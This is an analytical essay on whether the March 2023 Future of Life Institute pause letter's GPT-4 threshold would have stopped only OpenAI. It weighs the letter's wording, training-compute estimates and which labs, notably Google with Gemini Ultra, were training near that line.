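# Would the 2023 AI pause letter have frozen only OpenAI?

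## What the letter asked for and where it drew the line

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Critics objected that this would have stopped only OpenAI. Its rivals could have caught up during the pause, including xAI, which Elon Musk, who signed the letter, was incorporating that same month.

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Willison, 2023). GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word from an enormous body of text, and it also accepts images as input. Paying ChatGPT users got it at once, and developers could join a waiting list. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. On a standard test of multiple-choice questions in 57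 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4% right, against 70.7% for the best language model from any other developer under similar conditions. That comparison could only cover models whose developers had published their results, but it gave many people the impression that OpenAI was the only company at the front.

The letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter" (hereafter the pause letter), followed about two weeks later. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology, dated it 22 March and released it on Wednesday 29 March, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) and many other papers covered it. According to *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. The other signatories first learned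 of it when FLI asked them to sign.

The letter had over 1,100 signatories on its first day, according to the headline of Jeremy Kahn's (2023) Fortune article, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and 27,565 by 5 May. Besides Musk and Wozniak, prominent signatories included Bengio, a Turing Prize winner; Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Some signatories had a stake in the industry. The Future of Life Institute's PDF of the letter lists among the leading signatories the chief executives of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, and three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Nobody on that list gives OpenAI or Anthropic as an affiliation.

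The early list of signatures was also unreliable. Brandon Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that the names of Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were at the top before the press embargo ended. FLI's Anthony Aguirre told him that both signatures were fake. FLI then paused displaying new names and said it had checked the ones near the top directly.

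### The request, phrase by phrase

In its central sentence, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asks "all AI labs" to stop immediately, for "at least 6 months", any training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The dispute depends entirely on that last phrase, the GPT-4 threshold. The pause would apply to training runs, the computations lasting weeks or months that produce new models, but not to selling, using or studying a model.

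The letter asked every AI lab to pause, but only labs about to train a model more powerful than GPT-4 would have had to change their plans.

The letter asked for a pause of at least six months. During that time, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditing, that would make the systems they covered "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI did not specify what should happen if the six months ended without such protocols.

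FLI also asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". On paper this answers part of the charge, because the pause would not have met FLI's terms if OpenAI had stopped while another lab trained a system more powerful than GPT-4. But FLI did not name the key actors, and it gave no method of verification, which both Kahn and Wired pointed out on the first day. If the labs could not agree quickly, FLI wrote, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". A moratorium could have bound unwilling labs, but governments could hardly have imposed one within the six months.

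All other AI development could continue. FLI wrote that it wanted a step back from the race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", not "a pause on AI development in general". It wanted researchers to make existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy, and the FAQ confirmed that products already on the market could stay there. OpenAI could therefore have kept selling and improving GPT-4, but it would have lost the chance to move further ahead. Its rivals could have kept training new models up to GPT-4's level.

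OpenAI is also the only company named in the body of the letter. FLI quoted a recent OpenAI statement suggesting that at some point the most advanced projects might need independent review before training, and might agree to limit how fast they increased the computation used for new models. FLI responded, "We agree. That point is now."

### The missing words about GPT-5

The text on FLI's website today differs slightly from the one journalists first saw. Wired's story, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, quotes the core sentence as ending with "(including the currently-being-trained GPT-5)". GPT-5 was the expected name of OpenAI's next big model. Neither the current page nor the PDF of 5 May includes that phrase.

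It probably went at about the time the embargo ended, in the night of 28 to 29 March. Gorrell, describing the version from before the embargo lifted, wrote that Altman's fake signature made him appear to call on his own company to stop training GPT-5, which fits a text that still had the bracket. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, posted the text to the Effective Altruism Forum with the time stamp 04:04 on 29 March. If that is universal time, as such stamps usually are, it was a few minutes past midnight in New York. His copy has no bracket. Forum users can edit their posts later, though, so this is suggestive and no more. The firm limit comes from Wired, which added a note at 10:40 pm on 29 March to say that it had updated the story to match the final letter and that "an earlier draft of the letter contained an error". (The archived copy of the story still has the old quotation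 above that note, so the update was evidently incomplete.)

Wired did not say what the error was. The bracket is the most likely candidate, because the same update added a comment from an OpenAI spokeswoman, who said the company was not training GPT-5. FLI seems to have said nothing more about the error. Its FAQ two days later discussed the broken embargo and the fake signatures but not the bracket, and Aguirre's reply to Gorrell dealt only with the signatures. Altman brought the bracket up again at an MIT event in April, where he said an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed that GPT-5 was in training (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

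The deletion did not change the scope of the request, since either wording would have covered a GPT-5 training run, had there been one. The bracketed text does show that the drafters had OpenAI's training run in mind, which modestly supports the critics. But "including" presents GPT-5 as one case among others, and GPT-5 was probably the only future model that most readers could have named. The mistake also suggests that the drafters were guessing about what OpenAI was doing, which makes it a bit harder to believe that they had set the line to fit the company's actual schedule.

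### Why nobody could measure the line

Kahn noticed on the first morning that FLI had not defined "power". Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist and co-author of a paper the letter cites, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said at MIT that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause".

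They had a point, because one model can be more powerful than another at some tasks and less powerful at others. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports very uneven results. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam but below the 5th on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. On DROP, a test of reading comprehension and arithmetic, it scored 80.9, while an existing specialised system had scored 88.4. Nobody would call that system more powerful than GPT-4 overall, but the letter gives no rule for making such comparisons, and they would be much harder between two general-purpose models with different strengths.

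Timing is a further difficulty. A lab can test a model only once it has one, whereas a pause on training has to apply before the run starts. OpenAI had gone some way towards closing this gap. It predicted GPT-4's final loss (roughly, its average error in predicting the next piece of text) by fitting a curve to much smaller models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, C is the amount of computation in the training run, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the small runs, where c is the error that no amount of computation removes. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the prediction was very close. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But it conceded in the same report that some abilities remained hard to predict, so a rival lab could not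 have shown in advance that its next model would be weaker than GPT-4 across the board.

In its FAQ of 31 March, FLI addressed the objection that "we don't even know" what the phrase means. It answered that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could, "for example", apply to runs above some threshold. This quantity, called training compute, is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. One advantage of using it as the dividing line is that a lab can estimate it before training, because the lab knows roughly how many chips it will run and for how long.

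But FLI gave no figure, and it didn't stick to one criterion. At the top of the same FAQ, it described the request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". Size normally means the number of adjustable values inside a model, and a smaller model can use more training compute than a larger one if it trains on more text.

Compute was a reasonable proxy in 2023. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's exam results came mostly from the main training run and hardly at all from the later stage in which human feedback shapes the model's answers. Compute has since become a less reliable proxy. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put its effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model. A pause on models trained with more compute than GPT-4.5 would therefore not have covered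 GPT-5.

Even a lab that accepted the proxy in good faith had a more basic problem in March 2023, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI left the figure out of its technical report, along with the model's size, hardware and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The report graphs performance against compute, but OpenAI scaled the compute axes so that GPT-4 equals 1. An outsider could learn that a test model had used a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but not the absolute amount either model had used.

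Only OpenAI, then, knew exactly where the line was. Engineers at Google or Anthropic could estimate GPT-4's compute from outside, but they could not have known whether a planned run near that estimate was allowed. A cautious lab would have stopped well below the estimate. A less cautious one could have claimed to be under the line, and an auditor would have needed OpenAI's number to check that claim or any other lab's. This complicates the charge that the letter would have frozen only OpenAI, because the uncertainty might have held back other labs too, depending on how scrupulous they were.

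*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) records that the later US executive order on AI, unlike the letter, set a numerical threshold, with reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The requirements did not ban training such models, but a company could at least tell whether they applied. The same paper estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so several labs will soon be able to cross any fixed threshold that only one can cross today.

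FLI said in the FAQ that its call concerned "a very small pool of actors who possess this capability". FLI thereby conceded that most of the labs it had addressed would have had nothing to stop. It did not say whether the pool held one company or four.

### Two claims in one charge

The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis made an early version of the charge in a blog post of 30 March 2023, *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*. He wrote that the call "targets mainly the OpenAI company" and gave other companies time to catch up. If the drafters had wanted to reduce the risks, he argued, they could have set the threshold much lower and covered many more labs, including those that needed the time and were "now conveniently excluded".

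That passage contains two claims. The claim about effect is that the threshold would in practice have stopped only OpenAI. The claim about motive, insinuated by "conveniently", is that the letter, or a signatory's support for it, was meant to hold OpenAI back so that others could catch up. Either could be true without the other. FLI might have drawn the line at the most capable public model because it feared whatever came next, and affected only one company by accident. Or a signatory might have hoped to slow OpenAI down with a pause that would also have stopped Google.

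To test the claim about effect, we need to know what each lab was training, or about to train, between April and September 2023, and how that compared with GPT-4. Intentions don't affect the answer. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that "This is not about one company", but he was addressing the claim about motive.

Evidence of motive has to come from what particular people knew, said and did. Tegmark said that Musk had no part in the drafting, which agrees with the FAQ's account of the authorship. If that is right, Musk's interests might explain why he signed, but not why the drafters drew the line at GPT-4. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working towards models more powerful than GPT-4. Someone who expected no freeze would have had little reason to design the letter to freeze OpenAI, but Tegmark made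 this remark after the pause had failed to happen, when it was also the easiest thing to say.

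## OpenAI: the argument that the letter singled it out

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist with a background in quantum computing, gave the fullest early statement of the charge that the pause letter singled out OpenAI. He was spending the year there working on the theory of AI safety. His blog post *AI safety* (2023) explained why he had not signed the letter, though he sympathised with many of its goals. In an earlier post, *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he had disclosed his work at OpenAI, said he was answering strictly for himself, and called the letter "presumably targeted at OpenAI more than any other entity".

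He objected that the phrase "more powerful than" wasn't well defined. It presumably ruled out a larger model or more of the standard kind of training, but he asked whether it also ruled out more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. To the extent that the line did make sense, he thought it seemed "specifically tailored to tie the hands of OpenAI" while its competitors got a chance to catch up. He added that it "doesn't help" that the most famous signatory was Musk, who was trying to build a rival chatbot. He also found it striking that FLI had not consulted OpenAI, DeepMind or Google, which would all have had to agree to a pause.

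Not all of these objections support the charge that the letter singled out OpenAI. If the threshold left reinforcement learning open, it restricted OpenAI only loosely, since OpenAI could have kept improving GPT-4 that way. Failing to consult the labs was a poor way to win their agreement, but FLI seems to have treated them all alike, since its FAQ names no big lab among the people it consulted. The charge therefore depends on the point about tailoring. The word suggests intent, but Aaronson offered no evidence of intent apart from Musk's name, and otherwise described only an effect. He wasn't sure of the effect either. He asked whether a pause would "even force OpenAI to change its plans", and said that he didn't know and couldn't have told anyone if he had.

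Aaronson's job gave him a reason to object to a constraint on OpenAI. But his argument rests on the wording of the letter and on OpenAI's publicly known lead, so readers could check it without trusting him.

Spinellis had already made the same point on 30 March, in a more accusing tone. Bill Gates, co-founder of OpenAI's biggest investor, Microsoft, told Reuters in early April that he didn't think "asking one particular group to pause" would solve the challenges, but he didn't make clear which group he meant. The investor Reid Hoffman and, later, OpenAI in court made versions of the argument aimed at Musk in particular. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023), a long collection of reactions, lists the worry that a pause would "level the playing field" but attaches no name to it.

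In Mowshowitz's list, the worry is about safety as well as fairness. A lab with a clear lead can stop to examine a model that looks dangerous, while a lab with a close rival may feel that it can't. Mowshowitz replied that this matters only if OpenAI or Google would give up some of its lead at the right moment "reasonably often". He also doubted that OpenAI was ahead in the ways that mattered in the long run.

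### How much a rival could gain

A ceiling could shrink a leader's advantage. Suppose the leader's best model took 100 units of training compute, a rival's took 30, and each lab doubles its figure every six months. (The doubling is realistic, since it matches the estimate of fourfold growth a year.) Without a pause, they reach 200 and 60 after six months. With a six-month ceiling at 100, the leader stays at 100 and the rival still reaches 60, so the rival gains a lot of ground but doesn't catch up.

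The lead is easier to judge in months. Since each doubling takes six months, it is

lead = 6 × log₂(leader's compute / rival's compute)

which gives 10.4 months at the start and 4.4 months after the pause. The ceiling has taken exactly six months off the lead, because the leader stood still for six months while the rival kept going.

A closer rival that starts at 60 is only 4.4 months behind, so it reaches the ceiling during the fifth month and has to stop there too.

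| | Leader and distant rival | Leader and close rival |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 and 30 | 100 and 60 |
| Six months later, no pause | 200 and 60 | 200 and 120 |
| Six months later, ceiling at 100 | 100 and 60 | 100 and 100 |

In this example, the charge can't be true in full. A rival catches up within six months only if it starts at 50 or more, and any rival that starts above 50 reaches the ceiling before the pause ends. A rival that starts below 50 never has to stop, but it doesn't catch up either. The threshold could have frozen only OpenAI, or it could have let another lab catch up completely and then frozen that lab too. Which case applied in 2023 depends largely on how close Google was with Gemini, the model it was then developing.

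However, the letter said "at least" six months. If the pause had lasted ten and a half months, even the distant rival would have reached 100, and OpenAI would have lost its lead in training compute.

The example also makes the leader more passive than OpenAI would have been. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI could have kept collecting data, refining its methods and using its chips to improve GPT-4. It could then have trained GPT-5 six months late, but with almost six months' more progress built into it. If that is right, the leader would jump from 100 to nearly 200 soon after the ceiling lifts, and would permanently lose much less than six months. This is probably too optimistic, because engineers learn some things only from a very large training run. Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of a podcast with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team, reports that scaling up brought problems that smaller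 models had not shown.

### FLI's answers

The Future of Life Institute's FAQ of 31 March has no entry on rival companies. The closest question is whether a pause would "allow other countries to catch up". The institute replied that the pause concerned only "frontier runs by the largest of AI development efforts", that nobody "wins" by developing systems that may be uncontrollable, and that six months was too short for others to catch up. The institute was not answering Aaronson's objection, but its supporters could have used the same replies against him.

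The reply about time works for the distant rival in the example and fails for the close one. Even the distant rival cuts the lead by more than half. Mowshowitz took a similar line to FLI's, and added that if six months would cut into OpenAI's lead, then "the lead wasn't worth much". That may be fair for the long-term contest he had in mind, but a company selling a product could find a lead of a few months very valuable. (When someone suggested that FLI should have taken longer over the letter, Mowshowitz himself called two extra months "kind of a big deal".)

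The pause did cover every frontier run, but that is no answer if only one lab is ready to start one.

The claim that nobody "wins" is the most serious of the three because, if it is true, the lead isn't worth having. If the next model might escape human control, OpenAI loses nothing of value by building it six months later. But this persuades only people who already think the next model might be that dangerous. Aaronson agreed that a pause would be urgent on that assumption, but said he was "not yet on board" with the assumption itself. For someone with his view, OpenAI would lose a valuable lead in exchange for a doubtful benefit.

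FLI also wrote that the labs would probably like a pause but felt competitive pressure not to, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. In the example, a ceiling relieves it unevenly. The distant rival no longer has to worry about the leader pulling away, but the leader has to watch the rival go from 30 to 60. If competition kept OpenAI from slowing down, a ceiling set at its own level would have been hard for it to accept.

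### What OpenAI was training

This argument assumes that OpenAI was about to move past GPT-4, but Altman said it wasn't. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* records that he spoke by video link to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 April 2023, where the podcaster and AI researcher Lex Fridman asked him about the letter. Altman corrected the early draft's mention of GPT-5, then said of training that model, "We are not and won't for some time." Gizmodo quotes him as saying that the letter was "sort of silly" in that sense.

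Altman was more exact before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he said that OpenAI was not training "what will be" GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. The transcript runs his answer into Senator Josh Hawley's question, but the speaker is plainly Altman. Those six months would end in mid-November, whereas a six-month pause starting when FLI released the letter would have ended in late September.

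If Altman's account is right, the pause would not have interrupted a GPT-5 training run. In the example, the leader would have stayed at 100 for those six months even without the letter, and its rivals would still have gained on it. The pause could still have delayed OpenAI's next big model if the company needed large experimental runs to prepare for it.

Altman had an obvious interest in making the letter look misinformed, and his wording did not rule out other large training runs. Later evidence mostly supports him, although OpenAI was already planning a larger model at about the time of the letter. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI released its next larger model, GPT-4.5, known inside the company as Orion, in February 2025. In the podcast that Deciphr summarises, recorded that April, a member of the team says they started the project "basically two years ago or so", knowing that a big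 new cluster of chips was on its way. The letter would have allowed this planning, because it asked only for a pause in training.

A training run in mid-2023 complicates this. Deepa Seetharaman of the Wall Street Journal reported in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (2024) that OpenAI started the run then and that it doubled as a test of a new design for Orion. It went slowly, which suggested that "a larger full-scale training run", in the words of TechSpot's account of the report, would take an incredibly long time, so this was evidently not the full-scale run. Seetharaman connects the test with a project called Arrakis, but an earlier story, Victor and Holmes's *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback*, described that project differently. It reported that engineers began work on Arrakis in late 2022 as a way to run ChatGPT more cheaply,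 and that OpenAI had scrapped the launch by mid-2023. Neither account establishes whether any of this work used more compute than GPT-4.

OpenAI gave the firmest date for the full-scale run on 28 May 2024, when it announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model" (OpenAI, 2024). It did not name the model, but GPT-4.5, released nine months later, is the most likely candidate. The announcement puts the start of the run roughly eight months after a six-month pause would have ended. If the 2023 test was large enough to count, the pause might have delayed it, and whatever OpenAI learned from it, by a few months. If OpenAI was mainly waiting for its new cluster, even that delay might not have held it back.

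OpenAI also had ways to make progress that the ceiling would not have restricted. *OpenAI CEO says era of giant AI models is over* (Musto, 2023) reported that Altman, at the same MIT event, said the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and "We'll make them better in other ways". He also complained that the letter left out safety issues raised by other things OpenAI was doing on top of GPT-4. Aaronson had noticed this gap in the phrase "more powerful than", and it was useful to OpenAI, the company the letter was supposed to restrict. Altman was early in declaring the end of giant models, since OpenAI went on to build GPT-4.5. But according to Fortune, that was the last model it would make by the old method of using ever more data and ever bigger models.

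### A ceiling or a limit on growth

In the statement that FLI quoted in the letter, OpenAI had suggested limiting how fast training compute grows. FLI instead asked for a ceiling, which stops whoever has reached a certain level rather than slowing everyone covered by the same proportion, as a growth limit does.

Suppose that labs in the example may increase their training compute by at most 50% in six months. If they all increase it by the full 50%, the leader goes from 100 to 150, the close rival from 60 to 90, and the distant rival from 30 to 45, so the ratios between them stay the same. A growth limit would also have been easier for the labs to follow, because each could have worked out its allowance from its own last run without knowing GPT-4's training compute, which was secret.

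But this growth limit would let the leader train a model well above 100, which is what FLI wanted to prevent. If the danger depends on how powerful the strongest model is, limiting growth only postpones it, so FLI had a good reason to prefer a ceiling even though it affected some labs more than others.

A growth limit isn't neutral either. A strict 50% limit would protect the existing labs from newcomers, because a new company has no previous run to grow from. A looser version could bring back the original complaint. OpenAI's suggestion covered only "the most advanced efforts". If the distant rival didn't count as one of them, it would reach 60 while the leader reached 150, and the leader's advantage would fall from 3.3 times to 2.5.

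At the Senate hearing, Altman said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He said the easiest way to decide which systems needed a licence would be by the compute used to train them, though he would have preferred to go by what a model could do. But he rejected a "calendar clock pause". He wanted audits and safety standards that a model had to pass, and he asked what the labs were supposed to do when the six months ran out.

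The idea of slowing everyone together returned in July 2026 with "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from 1,224 employees of frontier AI labs, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier", but they did not yet ask for a slowdown or choose between a ceiling and a growth limit. According to the experts in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the labs want the same rules to bind every company at the same time. This would avoid the problem of 2023 unless the rule were a ceiling that only one company had reached.

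## Google, Anthropic and others: who else the line would have stopped

In March 2023 no other lab had published a model that matched GPT-4. But Google was very probably training a bigger one during the six months of the proposed pause, from 29 March to the end of September. The evidence that other labs were doing the same is thinner, and in Anthropic's case it is mostly about a plan.

### Google's Gemini

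Google was behind OpenAI that spring. Its best language model in March was PaLM, from 2022. PaLM 2 came out on 10 May, so Google had probably done most of the training for it by the time of the letter. *Gemini* (Anil, Borgeaud, Alayrac and colleagues, 2023), Google's technical report on the model that followed PaLM 2, reports that the largest PaLM 2 scored 78.4% on the 57-subject test where GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

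News of that next model came out at about the same time as the letter. According to Ynetnews' *AI wars*, which drew on a report in The Information, Google and DeepMind had set aside years of hostility because a competitor to GPT-4 would need enormous computing power. On 20 April Google merged DeepMind with its other big research group, Google Brain. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) presented the merger as an attempt to avoid falling further behind.

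On 10 May, six weeks into what would have been the pause, Google (2023) announced at its developer conference that Gemini was "still in training". This is the strongest evidence that the pause would have frozen more than OpenAI, because it came early and from the company itself. Google did have a reason to talk up an unfinished model, since investors were worried about ChatGPT.

The statement doesn't establish which Gemini model was in training on 10 May. Gemini is a family of models, and only the largest, Gemini Ultra, is comparable to GPT-4. Google may have been training a smaller version or running a test. It hasn't published the dates of the Ultra run. Thompson (2026), in *Google DeepMind Gemini*, guesses that the run lasted from May to November, and collects what Google's executives said during development. In June DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that development would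 take a number of months. By 18 September some outside testers reportedly had an early version, and on 3 November Hassabis said that Gemini was "still in sort of training or fine-tuning". Google published Ultra's results on 6 December and released the model in February 2024.

A rough calculation helps to narrow this down:

days = training compute / (chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × 86,400)

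Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training Gemini Ultra took 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. One of Google's TPUv4 chips can do at most 2.75 × 10^14 operations per second, and 40% of that is a reasonable guess for a large training run. Outside estimates of the number of chips range from about 57,000 to 77,000, which implies a run of 68 to 92 days. Google published the results on 6 December, so the run could have ended no later than about 30 November. Even the shorter run would then have had to begin by 23 September, just inside the six-month pause. Fine-tuning and testing also take time, so the real start was probably well before that. If the total compute was higher than Epoch AI's figure, as some outsiders think, the run was longer and began even earlier.

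So at least part of the run very probably fell within the window.

### Was Gemini Ultra over the line?

By training compute, Google's Gemini Ultra was probably more powerful than GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and that Gemini Ultra took about 2.4 times as much. Epoch AI labels both estimates "low-precision". Neither OpenAI nor Google has published its figure, and Google's report lists compute requirements as "Not reported".

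Epoch AI worked out GPT-4's compute from the hardware and the length of the training run. For Gemini Ultra, it combined guesses about the hardware with a second method, which infers compute from test scores. For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores and compute of models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate a new model's compute from its score. It takes the median of these estimates across the tests. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose true figures it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 2.6 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3 405B, when the true figure was 3.8 × 10^25, and more than four times the true figure for the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2.

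The average error, a factor of 2.2, is nearly as large as the 2.4-fold gap between the two estimates. Still, for Gemini Ultra to have used no more compute than GPT-4, both estimates would need to be off by a factor of about 1.5 in opposite directions, which is possible but probably not the case.

The test results are much closer. In Anil and colleagues' main comparison, Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 on eight of nine text benchmarks, but several margins were tiny, such as 53.2% to 52.9% on hard mathematics problems and 83.6% to 83.1% on reasoning tasks. Gemini Ultra led clearly on one coding test (74.4% to 67.0%) and lost badly on common-sense sentence completion (87.8% to 95.3%).

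Google's headline result depended on the testing method. Its researchers had each model reason through every question of the 57-subject test 32 times and took the consensus answer if there was one. Gemini Ultra scored higher that way, 90.0% to 87.3%. With the more usual method, which shows the model five solved examples first, GPT-4 scored higher, 86.4% to 83.7%. If FLI had meant ability rather than compute, Google could plausibly have argued that Gemini Ultra was not more powerful than GPT-4. But it could not have known this before the training run, and it was clearly trying to beat GPT-4.

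During a pause, Google could have trained Gemini up to GPT-4's level, roughly the first 29 to 39 days of the run at the speeds above, and then waited. It would have caught up with OpenAI but lost the chance to pass it. In the last section's worked example, a rival with less than half the leader's compute doesn't reach the ceiling within six months. Google probably started below half but would have reached it anyway, because big labs scale up in jumps. From PaLM 2 to Gemini Ultra, Google probably multiplied its compute by five or more in one step.

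If Altman was right that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, the pause would have done nearly the opposite of freezing only OpenAI. The threshold would most clearly have cut short Google's training run, and OpenAI would have stayed ahead, or level, for longer. OpenAI's mid-2023 test run for Orion might also have crossed the threshold, depending on its size.

### Anthropic's plan

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, had just released the first version of its model Claude to approved customers. Its spokesperson told Kahn that it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate" ways of making AI safer and pointed him to an older blog post, but did not commit the company to anything. Claude 2, released in July, slightly beat GPT-4's published score on one coding test, 70.0% to 67.0%, but scored 78.5% on the 57-subject test, well below GPT-4. It also does not appear on Epoch AI's list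 of models above 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold probably wouldn't have applied to it.

Anthropic was planning a bigger model, "Claude-Next", according to investor documents that TechCrunch reported on in April 2023. It was to be ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day and would cost a billion dollars over 18 months. Anthropic expected training to take on the order of 10^25 FLOP, which TechCrunch said was several orders of magnitude more than the biggest existing models had needed.

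Claude-Next's planned compute was about half of what GPT-4 had already used, on Epoch AI's estimate. The model would have been under the line by compute, though its intended ability put it far over. Neither number is firm, since companies write such documents to raise money and "on the order of" 10^25 could mean 3 × 10^25. But the episode shows how little the public knew about where GPT-4 stood.

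The model Anthropic actually built next was Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. Epoch AI estimates from test scores alone that its training took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too rough a figure to show whether it used more compute than GPT-4. Going by the release date, most of the training run probably came after September 2023. A pause of exactly six months would have done little to Anthropic, but the letter asked for "at least" six months, and a longer pause might have affected it more.

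### Inflection, Meta and the Chinese labs

These labs were further back. Inflection, a start-up that made a chatbot called Pi, is unusual in having reported its compute. It said that Inflection-2, announced in November 2023, used 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and later that the next version, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of GPT-4's compute. These figures allow a rough check on where the line was. If Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as the weaker Inflection-2, as Epoch AI assumes, then GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a little more than Epoch AI's own estimate. Either way, Inflection could have kept training models below the line.

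Meta was even further below the line. By its own figures, Llama 2, released in July 2023, had 70 billion adjustable values and was trained on 2 trillion pieces of text. Under a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per adjustable value for each piece of text, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the estimate for GPT-4. Meta did not pass GPT-4 on this measure until Llama 3.1 in 2024.

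The earliest Chinese model on Epoch AI's list is GLM-4, which Zhipu AI trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and released in January 2024. Baidu did not publish the training compute for Ernie 4.0, but its chief executive, Robin Li, said when he presented the model in October 2023 that it was in no way inferior to GPT-4. If he was right, Baidu would have come close to the line during the window.

| Lab | Best model in March 2023 | Next large run | When and how outsiders learned of it | Training compute (FLOP) | Would the threshold have stopped it by end of September? |
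|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | Test run for Orion, mid-2023 | 2024, press report | Unknown | Unclear |
| Google | PaLM | Gemini Ultra, in progress | 10 May 2023, Google | 5.0 × 10^25 | Very probably |
| Anthropic | Claude | Claude-Next, a plan | April 2023, press report | About 10^25 | Probably not |
| Anthropic | Claude | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024, release | 1.6 × 10^25 | Probably not |
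| Inflection | None public | Inflection-2 | November 2023, company | 1.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Meta | LLaMA | Llama 2 | July 2023, release | 8.4 × 10^23 | No |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-130B | GLM-4 | January 2024, release | 1.2 × 10^25 | No |
| Baidu | Ernie Bot | Ernie 4.0 | October 2023, company | Unpublished | Unclear |
| xAI | None | Grok-1 | November 2023, company | Not on Epoch AI's list | No |

The figures for Inflection-2, Llama 2 and GLM-4 are fairly reliable because they come from the company or from published sizes. The figures for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude 3 Opus could each be wrong by a factor of two. A model's absence from the list is also weak evidence, because Epoch AI counts another 22 models that it thinks used less than 10^25 FLOP but that may have used more.

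### What a critic could have known in March

Almost none of this was public when Spinellis made the charge on 30 March. He could see that OpenAI had the best model and could have read that Google was working on a competitor, but he couldn't have known that Google would try to surpass GPT-4 rather than match it. Even after Google's announcement in May, AIwire (2023) found it unclear whether Gemini would compete with GPT-4 or with GPT-5.

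One hint that Google had something to pause came from an interview with its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which the podcast Hard Fork published on 31 March. Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*, reports that the hosts, discussing the letter, asked why he couldn't just email his engineers and tell them to stop. Pichai answered, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He thought a pause could not work without governments. If Google had had nothing to pause, he could easily have said so, as Altman did for OpenAI two weeks later. He didn't, although a podcast answer is only weak evidence.

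On 28 August, Patel and Nishball (2023) forecast in *Google Gemini Eats The World* that Google would exceed GPT-4's training compute by a factor of five before the end of the year. Epoch AI's present estimate is about half that factor, which still puts Google well ahead of GPT-4. That the pause would have frozen only OpenAI was therefore a reasonable guess in March, but it was doubtful from May onwards and very hard to defend once Google had published its results in December.

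### No lab paused

None of the labs stopped. When the Guardian interviewed Tegmark on 21 September, the six months were running out and the letter had more than 30,000 signatures. Tegmark blamed intense competition between the companies, which was also why he had not expected the letter to stop them. He said that many corporate leaders had told him privately they wanted a pause, but that they were stuck in a "race to the bottom" and "no company can pause alone".

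Nobody can check the private conversations, and the explanation reflects well on both Tegmark and the executives. But it fits what Pichai said publicly in March. It also fits Google's behaviour, since Google was behind and was developing its biggest model yet, which gave it the least reason of any company to pause first.

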